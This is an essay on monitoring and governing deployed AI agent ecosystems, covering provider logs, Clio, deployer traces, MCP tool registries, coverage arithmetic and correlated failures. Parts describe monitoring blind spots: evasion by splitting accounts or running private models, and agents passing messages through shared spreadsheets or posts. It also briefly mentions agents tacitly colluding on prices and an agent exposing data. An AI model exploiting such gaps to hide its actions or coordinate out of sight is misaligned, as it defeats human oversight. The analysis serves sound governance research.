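# Can Monitoring Systems Understand an AI Ecosystem Well Enough to Govern It?

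## What it means to monitor, understand and govern an AI ecosystem

Monitoring an AI ecosystem means collecting information about many deployed AI systems at once, covering who uses them, what they do, how they affect one another and what harm follows. It differs from evaluation, in which a developer tests one model before release. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) uses a 2024 definition from Reuel and colleagues, who describe monitoring as the collection of information about stakeholders, trends and impacts in the AI ecosystem. It also reports their view that governments and researchers have so far done this poorly. The paper lists signals such as surveys, usage data and trends in computing power.

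Several recent proposals would have automated monitors continuously follow the whole population of AI systems and adjust as it changes. This is attractive because AI systems now act faster than people can review their actions, and some failures come from exchanges between systems with different owners. It is less clear whether monitors could learn enough to support governance, partly because "monitor", "understand" and "govern" can each mean several things.

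### One purchase, three firms, two models

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or making payments, rather than only producing text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a loop. A language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. The study does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

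Suppose a father asks a shopping agent to buy a child's car seat by Friday. One firm runs the shopping agent on a language model, Model A. The agent finds a shop whose own agent, running on Model B, answers enquiries and quotes prices. The two exchange offers and settle. A payment service, the third firm, screens the transaction for fraud with Model A and moves the money. (Words like "settle" and "negotiate" describe a pattern of outputs here, and imply nothing about what goes on inside the software.)

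The AI ecosystem is the population of deployed models and agents, together with the people, firms, tools and networks through which they affect one another. It includes the father, the shop's stock system and the card network. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI agent society" more narrowly, requiring individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and scale. Under that definition, independent agents dealing with one another across the open internet under no common rules are not a society, but they are part of an ecosystem, and perhaps the hardest part to govern. The paper also gives two or three agents negotiating prices as an example of a group too small to form communities or produce complex market dynamics. The car seat purchase has the same limit, since it shows the links between systems but not what a market full of such links would do.

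Telemetry is the machine-made record of what a system did, including prompts, outputs, tool calls, messages and times. Even for this small purchase, the telemetry may be split among several parties. The developer of Model A may hold the shopping agent's prompts and the payment service's fraud checks, the developer of Model B may hold the shop's side of the negotiation, and the payment service may hold the amount and the accounts. Each of these is a vantage point, a place from which someone can collect signals.

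A monitor is a computational system that collects such signals and turns them into estimates, alerts or interventions. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), laws and standards typically give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system, which watch their own operational data. Incident databases and market regulators cover the wider industry but rely mainly on media reports and public disclosures. A monitor of the ecosystem would need that wider coverage, with detail close to what organisations have about their own systems.

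Governing means setting limits on conduct and enforcing them. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) distinguishes this from observation, and does not call a system a "monitor" if it can block an action, because it is then part of the control. That definition is stricter than common usage, but the distinction between observing and governing is sound. For example, a program that flags a fraudulent payment a minute after the money has left has monitored the payment but not governed it.

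### Complicated and complex

A mechanical watch is complicated. It has many parts, but a watchmaker can take it apart, learn what each piece does and work out how the whole will run. Poli's rule of thumb in *A Note on the Difference Between Complicated and Complex Social Systems* is that the causes of a complicated problem can be told apart and dealt with one by one, while a complex problem comes from many interacting causes and has to be handled as a whole.

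The standard definition of a complex system comes from Simon (1962), who in *The Architecture of Complexity* calls a system complex if it has a large number of parts "that interact in a nonsimple way". Even if we know the parts and the laws of their interaction, we cannot easily infer the properties of the whole. Simon meant this as a practical difficulty, since those properties may still follow from the parts in principle.

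Simon also described a large class of complex systems, which he called nearly decomposable, in which working part by part nearly succeeds. One example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* per degree of difference between them. In a table of these rates with the cubicles listed room by room, the large values sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. If temperatures start out uneven, each room evens out within hours, almost independently of the others, and the whole building evens out over days. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the entire building.

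Monitoring is easier if firms are like rooms, with strong coupling inside each and weak links between them, because a few indicators per firm might then be enough. Some of the present ecosystem does look like this. Reid and colleagues, who consulted industry in mid-2026, report that organisations rarely design several agents to coordinate. The customer-facing systems they describe are tightly scoped, and often only one agent is active at a time, passing the case on with its full context. But they also find that consumers' agents are starting to appear as "users" of companies' services, which is the sort of link the car seat purchase depends on.

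Shared models also weaken the separation between parts of the ecosystem. The shopping agent and the payment service both run on Model A, so a flaw in that model can appear in both at once, even if they never exchange a message. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) applies Simon's definition to AI and gives this as a main reason to expect cascades, because a minor defect in a widely used model can spread to every setting that relies on it. Simon noted a similar exception in economics, where most industries interact strongly with only a few others but household consumption is linked to nearly all of them.

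Poli thinks it matters a great deal whether a system is complex or merely complicated, because the two differ in type. He holds that no quantity of data turns a complex system into a complicated one, and that every model of a complex system is incomplete and drifts away from it over time. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, applies the same distinction to AI policy and warns that regulators who treat the ecosystem as merely complicated will overestimate their control of it. Both may be right that the models are incomplete, but an incomplete model can still support a particular decision, as weather forecasts do. Simon's ε makes the distinction one of degree, because how weak the links must be depends on how large an error the decision can tolerate.

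### Three senses of "understand"

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) sorts the uses of data into three tasks. Description summarises what happened. Prediction maps some features of the world to others, such as a patient's test results to the chance of death within a week. Counterfactual prediction estimates what would have happened had something been different, which is what decision-makers usually need. The paper gives the example of an algorithm that predicts which heart-failure patients will die within five years. A previous hospital stay may be a strong predictor of death, but this doesn't mean that keeping patients out of hospital would save lives.

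The shop example has the same gap. Suppose a monitor has a perfect log of 1,000 car seat purchases, including every message and payment. In 500 of them, the shopping agent told the shop's agent that the buyer had a deadline, and the average price was $160. In the other 500 it did not, and the average was $150. The log fully describes the purchases, and it also helps predict prices, because a disclosed deadline goes with a price about $10 higher. A regulator who is considering forbidding shopping agents to disclose deadlines needs to know whether buyers would then pay less.

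In one possible world, the shop's agent charges more whenever it receives a deadline. The ban removes that cue, and the average price over all purchases falls from $155 to $150. In another, the agent ignores deadlines and sets prices by stock, charging $165 when seats are scarce and $145 when they are not. Buyers tend to be in a hurry when seats are scarce, such as before the holidays, so three quarters of purchases with a deadline fall in scarce weeks, compared with one quarter of the others. Purchases with a deadline therefore average $160 (three quarters at $165 and one quarter at $145), and the others average $150. These are the same averages as before, but in this world the ban doesn't change prices.

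Let *T* = 1 if the agent disclosed a deadline and *T* = 0 if it did not, and let *Y* be the price. The log gives E[*Y* | *T* = 1] − E[*Y* | *T* = 0], which is $10 in both worlds. The regulator needs E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)], where *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are the prices the same purchase would have had with and without disclosure. This is $10 in the first world and zero in the second. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the general point that high predictive accuracy does not identify a causal effect.

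More telemetry helps if it covers the right variables. With the shop's stock levels, the monitor could compare purchases made under equal scarcity and tell the two worlds apart. But somebody has to suspect that stock matters, and adjusting for every available variable instead can mislead. Hernán and colleagues give the example of smoking in pregnancy. Birthweight is associated with both smoking and infant death, so an automatic procedure might adjust for it. But smoking lowers birthweight, and adjusting for birthweight makes smoking look protective for small babies. In the shop, adjusting for the number of offers exchanged could mislead in the same way if disclosing a deadline shortens the haggling.

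An experiment avoids much of this. The shopping firm could randomly choose, for each purchase, whether its agent mentions the deadline. The difference in average price would then estimate the effect without any theory of how the shop sets prices. Hernán and colleagues consider randomisation the best remedy, but note that it is often infeasible, too slow or unethical in very complex systems. Another limitation in an ecosystem is that a trial on a few hundred purchases measures only what happens when a few agents stop mentioning the deadline. If all of them stopped, the shop might start to infer urgency from the delivery speed they choose.

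Some questions about interventions are easier. Hernán and colleagues grant that prediction and causal inference merge when a system's rules are known, as in the board game Go. The payment service's spending cap is such a rule, so a monitor can compute from the log alone how many past purchases a $150 cap would have blocked, but not what the shopping agents would have done next.

Monitoring can describe an AI ecosystem without showing how to govern it. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to one another, is an example. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) finds power-law scaling there, along with heavy-tailed distributions, in which a few extreme cases make up much of the total. It argues that such statistical measures can characterise the collective even while each agent remains a black box. But the same patterns appear in biological networks, financial markets and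 human social platforms, which work by very different mechanisms, so they give the site's operator little guidance on which change would calm a runaway thread.

### Well enough for what?

The standard a monitor must meet depends on the job. Four jobs recur in the literature on governing agents.

*Stopping an act.* The payment service must decide within a second or so whether to release the money. It needs a prediction about this one transaction and the power to refuse it. It does not need an explanation of why car seat prices rose in November, but it must keep false alarms rare enough that honest buyers can get their seats.

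*Attributing an act.* Reid and colleagues define attribution as assigning causal responsibility for an outcome to the agents whose actions produced it and to the people or firms behind them. Suppose the father ends up with two seats and two charges. Someone has to join three firms' logs and establish whether the shopping agent ordered twice or the shop's agent misread a confirmation, so time matters less here than the quality of the record. Reid and colleagues add that some outcomes have no single point of failure.

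*Limiting a risk across a population.* The goal here is to limit a rate or probability across many systems, such as the chance that a flaw in Model A disables fraud checks at dozens of payment services in one afternoon. This doesn't require identifying individual purchases, but someone does need to know what would lower the risk, for instance requiring a share of services to use a different model.

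A regulator who banned the disclosure of deadlines would want to know a year later whether to keep or revise the ban. The regulator would have to estimate the ban's causal effect over a long period in which firms have reacted to it, and decide what evidence would count. Kolt and colleagues observe that leading AI governance frameworks provide for their own amendment without saying what information should trigger it. They find it unclear, for example, what the European Union would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list. They do not think this is necessarily a defect, since rules that try to foresee every contingency also fail.

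Existing monitoring regimes specialise in different tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) proposes models for governing AI in use, including financial transaction monitoring and drug safety surveillance. Banks check customers and report suspicious transactions one at a time, which suits stopping harmful activity and identifying who is responsible. Drug regulators collect reports of adverse events, which suits detecting a raised risk among many patients. The financial regime took thirty years to build across more than 200 jurisdictions, and according to the paper, it withstands evasion only because those jurisdictions coordinate.

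### Six premises

The case for governing an AI ecosystem through monitors depends on six premises. Limiting a risk across the whole population, with monitors that adapt as it changes, requires all six, while blocking one stolen card requires only some of them.

1. **Signals from enough of the ecosystem reach the monitor.** The share of systems or interactions that supply signals is the monitor's coverage. A monitor fed only by the developer of Model A would receive nothing that the shop's agent did outside its exchanges with the other two firms.

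2. **The signals include behaviour that arises between systems.** If the agents of twenty shops drift to the same high price with no instruction to do so, each log contains ordinary quotations. The pattern appears only when someone puts the logs side by side.

3. **The monitor's model is good enough to choose a response.** "Model" here means a representation of how the parts of the ecosystem affect one another, which may or may not involve a language model. In the shop, it must be good enough to distinguish a price driven by deadlines from a price driven by stock. Cybernetics and control theory place formal limits on how crude such a model can be.

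4. **The model stays good when the monitored parties adapt.** Paz argues that firms learn and reorganise around a rule, so that the rule becomes part of the environment it was meant to correct. A shop that reads urgency from delivery speed has done this.

5. **The measured quantity stands for the conduct or harm at issue.** A rule against exploiting a buyer's urgency concerns exploitation. The log contains prices and messages, which serve as a proxy, and a high price in a week of real scarcity may exploit nobody.

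6. **Findings reach someone able to act in time.** The developer of Model A can cut off the shopping agent but cannot order the shop to refund a buyer; a consumer regulator may be able to order the refund but receives no telemetry. Timing adds its own difficulty. Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to an epidemic, in which closing borders works best at the start, when officials know least about the disease, and may achieve little by the time the evidence is in.

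## What monitors of deployed AI systems can and cannot see

No organisation receives signals from the whole AI ecosystem. A monitor has to use records that developers, cloud companies and other firms keep for their own reasons, along with traces that anyone can collect in public. These sources differ in what they contain and who can read them.

| Vantage point | What it records | Who holds it | What it misses |
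|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers' logs | Prompts, outputs, requests to use tools | The company that runs the model | Other providers' models; most events outside the model |
| Summaries of those logs | Groups of similar conversations and their sizes | The provider, and anyone it shares them with | Rare events; often business customers |
| Deployers' traces | Steps, tool calls and results inside one agent system | The firm that runs the agent | Other firms' systems; detail that costs too much to keep |
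| Cloud and chip records | Customer, amount of computing power, duration | Cloud companies, chip makers and sellers | What the software does; small models on private machines |
| Agent IDs and protocol records | Which agent made a request, and for whom | The service that receives the request; the issuer of the ID | Agents without IDs; agents that use websites as a person would |
| Public tool registries | Tools on offer, download counts | Anyone | Actual use; private tools |
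| Detection of AI-written text | Share of published text that a classifier labels as AI-written | Anyone | Unpublished work; actions other than writing |
| Incident reports | Harms that someone noticed and reported | Databases, regulators, firms | Unnoticed harms; how often systems ran without harm |

### Model providers' logs

A company that runs a model for its customers can log every prompt it receives and every output it returns. These logs cover much of an agent's activity, because the results of its tool calls are also sent to the model. The developer of Model A could have a record of the shopping agent's search for car seats, its offers to the shop and the shop's replies. But the developer learns about events outside the model only from the software that runs the agent. If that software wrongly reports that a payment went through, the log will record the payment as successful.

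No team could read the millions of messages that users send each day, and many contain sensitive information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-stage system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to summarise usage without having staff read the raw conversations.

1. A language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. For a father choosing a car seat, the answer might be "compare child car seats". Clio also records attributes such as the language and the number of turns.
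2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. This reduces the sum of ‖*x* − *μ*‖² over all conversations, where *x* is a conversation's embedding and *μ* is the centre of its group.
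3. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary.
4. Clio groups the groups, so that thousands of narrow topics fall under a few dozen broad ones.
5. Analysts browse the result as a map, which they can colour by other attributes, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

Clio also discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the finished summaries and removes those that contain private information. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense does not keep providers from doing this. To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, this result only measures how well Clio recognises topics, and a topic such as "online shopping" covers both honest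 and dishonest conduct.

Grouping can still expose misuse that no single conversation reveals. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating, and removed them. For such safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Clio never analyses the behaviour of a specific individual or customer. The public summaries can therefore help estimate a risk across a population, but are of little use for attributing an act to a particular individual or customer.

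The published results also left out business customers, including everyone who used Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. The firm behind the shopping agent would be one of these customers. Anthropic's internal safety runs do include part of the API traffic. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio will miss a single case of extreme misuse, cannot show that a behaviour is absent, and may miss harmful requests that a user has split between several companies' models.

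Anthropic's later usage reports, the Anthropic Economic Index, fill some of these gaps. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) included API transcripts from November 2025 and had Claude answer fixed questions about each one, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy Claude had, and whether it succeeded. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) covered a week in February 2026, which allowed comparison with November. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled often enough to follow usage by the hour. The series now gives a monitor some idea of what agents built on Claude do and how this changes. But Claude rates the success of its own work, and Anthropic acknowledges in the June edition that it had lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside user sessions. It has started surveying people to learn about those effects.

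Outsiders depend on the provider for all of this. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research institutions design and run their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. It believes these were the first public, independent studies by outside researchers of an AI company's own usage data. According to Anthropic's account of the pilot's methods, Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai. METR, which evaluates AI agents, studied about 250,000 from the coding agent Claude Code, from before and after the release of a new model. Anthropic decided whose conversations the researchers could study. All of them came from consumer accounts, and Anthropic staff reviewed every group before sharing it.

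Wider access also raises the risk to users. Anthropic commissioned an outside privacy audit of the pilot, and the testers could not identify anyone. But Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that layered protections like Clio's can leak private information about individual users. They argue that the audit assumed too weak an adversary to rule this out. Providers could require larger groups or publish less detail, but monitors would then miss more rare cases, which may be the ones regulators most want to know about.

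### Deployers' traces

The firm that deploys an agent can record what happens between calls to the model, including which tools ran, what data they touched and when a person stepped in. This is the most detailed record of an agent's conduct, but firms keep it inconsistently. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange with other agents would be too expensive. Even if the bank were willing to pay, it would not have the full record, because other companies own parts of it and do not share them.

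Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that firms log more where an agent's task carries more risk, and that the industry agree on a common format for traces. They cite network security, where companies learned to sample traffic, for example by recording one packet in every thousand. This advice is sensible for a bank monitoring its own agents but works less well for a monitor of the ecosystem, because a firm judges risk by what its agent could do to the firm and its clients. An agent that only compares prices may be rated low-risk and leave few records, even if thousands of copies are moving a market.

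The European Union's AI Act does not yet close the gap. It divides duties between the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents worsen the existing differences in what these parties know. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category many agents may fall outside, and lawmakers have postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

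### Computing power, identity and protocols

Cloud companies know which customers rent their chips, how many and for how long, while chip makers and sellers know where they shipped the hardware. These records cover even models whose developers publish nothing, and anyone who needs thousands of chips will find them hard to avoid. Researchers hope that mechanisms built into chips and data centres could eventually verify compliance with international agreements. But computing records reveal little about what AI systems are doing. A thousand honest shopping agents may produce the same bill as a thousand fraudulent ones, and a model small enough to run on a laptop may leave no billing record.

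An agent ID is a credential that ties an agent's actions to an identifiable agent and a responsible person or firm. If the shopping agent presented one, the shop and the payment service could store it with their records. An investigator could later match the three logs, which would address one of the main obstacles to attribution. Developers have converged further on such credentials than on tools for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour, but compliance with identification norms is still patchy. Some popular agents also ignore *robots.txt*, the file where a website states which pages automated visitors may fetch.

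Agents also increasingly communicate through common protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, Agent2Agent connects them to one another, and the Agent Payments Protocol handles purchases. A service that receives a request through such a protocol can log it in a standard form, which is much easier to compare across firms than free text. However, an agent can often avoid the protocol by using a browser to buy from a shop's website. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) notes that such agents are hard to tell apart from human visitors, which is one reason scholars have proposed agent IDs. If the IDs are voluntary, operators with something to hide can leave them off. A shop could refuse agents without IDs, but it would first have to recognise them as agents.

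### What public tools reveal

Monitors can also study agents without access to private logs by looking at public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Since the protocol's release in November 2024, developers have been publishing "MCP servers", small programs that each give an agent one or more tools for tasks such as searching for tickets, editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. An agent can only act through the tools it has, so the public tools give some idea of what agents can do.

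Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found 73,338 candidate MCP servers on GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a registry of such servers. Stein removed duplicates and unpopular entries and used a language model to reject those that were not real servers, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Human validators agreed with this classification 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the two main software package registries, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers.

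Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The monitor is part of a continuing collaboration between the Institute and the Bank of England. Public tools can also give early notice of features that AI companies later build into their own products. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, Anthropic built in a calendar tool in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August.

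Stein acknowledges that a download shows someone installed a server but does not show that an agent used it. The counts leave out cached copies, private mirrors and servers that run remotely, so they may reflect what developers are trying out more than what companies use every day. They also miss tools that firms build for themselves, which may include some of the most consequential ones.

The 65% also depends on Stein's choice to count one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Someone who installs a browser server just to read web pages therefore still adds to the total for action tools. On one of the two registries, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so a few popular packages could drive much of the trend. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the figure measures which capabilities people installed, and agents may use them in quite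 different proportions.

A registry can show that browser tools are popular, but not whether an agent used one to book a flight or to commit fraud. The method may also become less useful as agents improve. Coding agents now write tools, and 62% of the servers published in February 2026 showed signs of AI assistance, up from 6% in January 2025. Stein expects tool monitoring to stop working if agents build their own tools whenever they need them, since they would have no reason to publish those tools.

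### Documents, disclosures and incident reports

Monitors can also look for AI-generated text. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* tested this on 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese sources. Pangram, a commercial classifier, split each document into sections and estimated what fraction of the text came from AI. Documents from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, provided a baseline close to zero. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing. The average fraction was 7% for the Chinese sources (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%) and 5% for the American ones (1% to 11%).

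These intervals overlap too much to say which government uses AI more. Scores also varied within each country. One of the highest Chinese scores, 13%, came from the regulator that writes many of the country's rules for generative AI. In the United States, an army journal scored 10%, while releases from the White House science office scored zero, though that is weak evidence because the 2026 sample included only five of them. The paper also warns that detectors are brittle, that there is little independent testing of Pangram on Chinese text, and that the scores may reflect the staff who draft documents more than policymakers.

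The pilot shows that outsiders can learn something about organisations that disclose little, at low cost and without their cooperation. The method works because governments publish a lot of prose, which most agents don't. If agents bought a thousand car seats, for example, the purchases would leave nothing for a text classifier to analyse.

Developers' disclosures are another public source. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agents, built from published information and correspondence with developers. It found that developers generally shared plenty about what their agents could do, but only limited information about safety and risk management. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has more detailed entries on 30 widely used agents, covering their autonomy, evaluation, safety and interaction with the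 rest of the ecosystem. It notes that even basic questions, such as the domains in which agents are deployed, still lack clear answers. A monitor can use such an index to learn which widely used agents exist and what their developers claim about them, but not what the agents have done recently.

Incident reports come closest to the harm that regulators care about, but somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and decide to report it. A buyer who pays $10 too much for a car seat will probably do none of these. Reports also don't record how much AI systems are used. Stein finds that monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from about 80,000 to 14 million in roughly a year, a factor of 175. If reported agent incidents had risen tenfold in that time, a chart of the reports alone would show a growing problem, even though reported incidents per download had fallen sharply. Incident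 reports are therefore better for discovering types of failure than for measuring how common they are.

### Where the records run out

Internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own models inside the company, is hidden from nearly all of these vantage points. It often happens before any public release. The developer has complete logs, but everyone else has almost no information. The uses may be among the most consequential, such as automating AI research or supervising other AI systems. Even simple measures, like how research effort is divided between people and AI, are still at an early stage. Having complete logs also does not guarantee that the developer will respond quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Researchers are still working on secure channels to keep regulators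 informed of important internal uses.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, in which case the developer receives no prompts or outputs. If a hosting company runs the model for its customers, that company can still keep logs. By common benchmarks, open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability, so the unmonitored part of the ecosystem includes quite capable systems. Researchers are working on ways to trace a model's origin, such as hiding a watermark in its parameters. Tracing could show which model a fraudulent agent uses, but not what else the agent has done, and it is not yet clear how well such watermarks survive further training.

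Agents can also pass information through channels that nobody treats as a conversation. One agent might write a line in a shared spreadsheet, or a post on Moltbook, that another agent reads an hour later. The providers' logs would show one agent writing text and another reading some. A monitor would also need the spreadsheet company's records to work out that a message had passed between them. Agents that do more of their work through a browser have more of these channels.

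A determined person can evade most of the methods in this section, for instance by spreading requests over several accounts or running a private model. The methods are still useful for detecting people who don't take such precautions. Much of the present gap in monitoring exists because companies have not adopted common standards or put existing techniques into practice, and that part could shrink without any scientific advance.

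The systems that remain unobserved may also differ from the rest. Suppose a monitor has logs for 60% of agents, and fraudsters prefer models that nobody logs. If the fraud rate is 1% among the logged agents and 5% among the others, the overall rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%, more than two and a half times the 1% estimated from the logs. Collecting more data from the same 60% would not correct the error, though logs from a random 60% of agents could give a very accurate estimate.

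### Coverage of interactions

A monitor that covers most agents may still have complete records of only a minority of their interactions with one another. Suppose again that a monitor holds logs for 60% of agents, and that all agents are equally active and choose partners at random. On average, it would hold both agents' logs for 36% of two-agent interactions (0.6 × 0.6), one agent's logs for 48%, and neither agent's for 16%. For chains of three agents, such as a shopping agent, a shop's agent and a payment agent, it would have the full record in only 21.6% of cases (0.6³).

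In general, a monitor that covers a share *p* of agents has complete records for *p*ᵏ of the interactions among *k* agents. To have complete records for 90% of two-agent interactions, it would need logs for about 95% of agents. For 90% of three-agent chains, it would need about 97%.

One agent's log is often enough to recover the messages, because it includes what the agent received. The developer of Model A can read the shop's offer of $160, but it cannot tell whether the shop's agent raised the price because of the deadline or because seats were scarce, since that information is in the other agent's log. Whether 36% or 84% is the relevant figure depends on whether the monitor needs only the messages or also the reasons for them.

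Agents do not really choose partners at random. Many will deal mostly with agents from the same provider, perhaps because a company buys all its agents from one supplier. Suppose the monitor's 60% consists of all the agents of certain providers. Let *h* be the probability that an agent's partner comes from its own provider for this kind of reason, and suppose that it otherwise picks from the whole population at random. The share of interactions with both sides on record is then

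0.6 × [*h* + 0.6(1 − *h*)] = 0.36 + 0.24*h*.

If *h* is one half, this is 48%, compared with 36% under random mixing. If each link in a three-agent chain forms the same way, the share of chains that are fully covered rises from 21.6% to 38.4% (0.6 × 0.8²).

This improvement is less useful than it looks, because it comes entirely from interactions inside a single provider, which that provider could have examined by itself. Suppose the monitor has logs from one provider with 40% of agents and another with 20%, while a third provider, which shares nothing, has the other 40%. Under random mixing, 64% of interactions are between providers, and the monitor has both sides of a quarter of these. When *h* is one half, only 32% of interactions are between providers, and the monitor still has both sides of a quarter of them. If the 60% came from one large provider, the monitor would not have both sides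 of any interaction between providers.

Clustering can also make coverage worse. If shoppers' agents tend to run on one company's model and shops' agents on another's, most purchases will involve both companies' models. A monitor that covers 60% of equally active agents could see both sides of anywhere from 20% to 60% of interactions, depending on who deals with whom. The worst case, 20%, occurs when every agent outside the monitor's coverage deals only with agents inside it.

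Sampling reduces coverage further. If two firms each keep a random one in a thousand of the exchanges between their agents, only one exchange in a million will appear in both firms' records. They could avoid this by selecting exchanges by a shared transaction number, for example keeping every exchange whose number ends in 000. But that requires the firms to agree on a common format. Securing that agreement may help a monitor more than signing up another provider.

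The operators of a monitoring system may not know what share of agents it covers, because they cannot count the agents it does not observe. They could estimate the share from a second, independent record. If a payment company has dealt with 1,000 agents and 600 of them also appear in the monitoring system's logs, then 60% is a reasonable estimate, provided that the payment company's agents are typical. Agents that run on private copies of open-weight models and pay in cryptocurrency may be missing from both records. The true coverage would then be lower than 60%, and comparing the records would not show by how much.

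## Behaviour that arises between AI systems

Even a monitor with every log from every firm could miss collective behaviour, a pattern across a group of systems that cannot be seen by examining any one of them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) similarly defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises through the interaction of its parts and cannot be deduced from the parts alone.

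Suppose again that the agents of twenty shops drift to the same high price for car seats. At least three different causes could be at work:

- **Shared cause.** All twenty agents run on Model B, which tends to quote high. They would do this even if they never received a rival's price.
- **Interaction.** Each agent responds to the others' prices, and together they settle at a high level that none of them would have chosen alone.
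- **Inheritance.** The agents run on different models, but the developers trained those models on Model B's output, and the tendency to quote high came with it.

Only interaction strictly fits the definition from Darius and colleagues. The other two belong here because prices look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Correcting Model B would solve the problem if it were the shared cause, but might do little if agents were raising prices in response to one another. It also would not change any models already trained on Model B's output.

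De Mooy (2026), in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, divides the subject differently. Her "sequential influence" is inheritance, as when open models trained on GPT-4's outputs pick up its phrasing and caution, and her "emergent coordination" is interaction. "Cultural transmission" is the wider spread of themes, metaphors and styles of refusal among models that learn from one another's text. This seems to be inheritance repeated over many developers and generations, and it produces a population with so much in common that its members may fail in the same way. De Mooy worries about this uniformity, but her three mechanisms don't separately cover the simplest case, in which many firms use the same model at the same time.

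Other taxonomies start from the harm. Darius and colleagues consider herding, tacit collusion, chaotic markets, and agents that develop their own means of communication in an electricity grid run partly by trading agents, and, in a welfare system, agents that come to score citizens without anyone having set up a scoring scheme. They call a risk systemic if it threatens a whole system or large parts of it, and they think such risks depend heavily on the domain. These lists are more useful for deciding what to worry about than for deciding what to measure, because the same behaviour can have different causes. Trading agents might all sell at once because they copy one another, or because they share a model and received the same news.

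### Failures with a common cause

Suppose that 1,000 payment agents each fail to screen for fraud in 1% of hours. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical hour, and rarely more than twenty. The chance that all of them fail in the same hour is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If every failure instead comes from one flaw in Model A that affects all the agents at once, the chance that they all fail in a given hour is 1%. That amounts to about 88 hours a year with no fraud screening.

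Each agent's log shows a 1% failure rate whether the agents fail independently or share a flaw. The population also averages ten failures per hour in both cases. The difference appears only when someone compares the logs hour by hour, and two logs are enough if the flaw is the only cause of failure. Two independent agents fail together in 0.01% of hours, while two agents with a shared flaw fail together in 1%.

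Most real populations probably fall somewhere in between. Let *n* be the number of agents, *p* the failure rate of each, and *ρ* the correlation between the failures of any two. The variance of the number of failures in an hour is then

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

If 1,000 agents each fail in 1% of hours, independently of one another, the number failing in a given hour has a standard deviation of about 3. A correlation of only 0.01 between agents raises it to more than 10. Yet a given pair would still fail together only about twice in 10,000 hours, compared with once if they were independent, so nobody comparing two agents' logs would notice the correlation.

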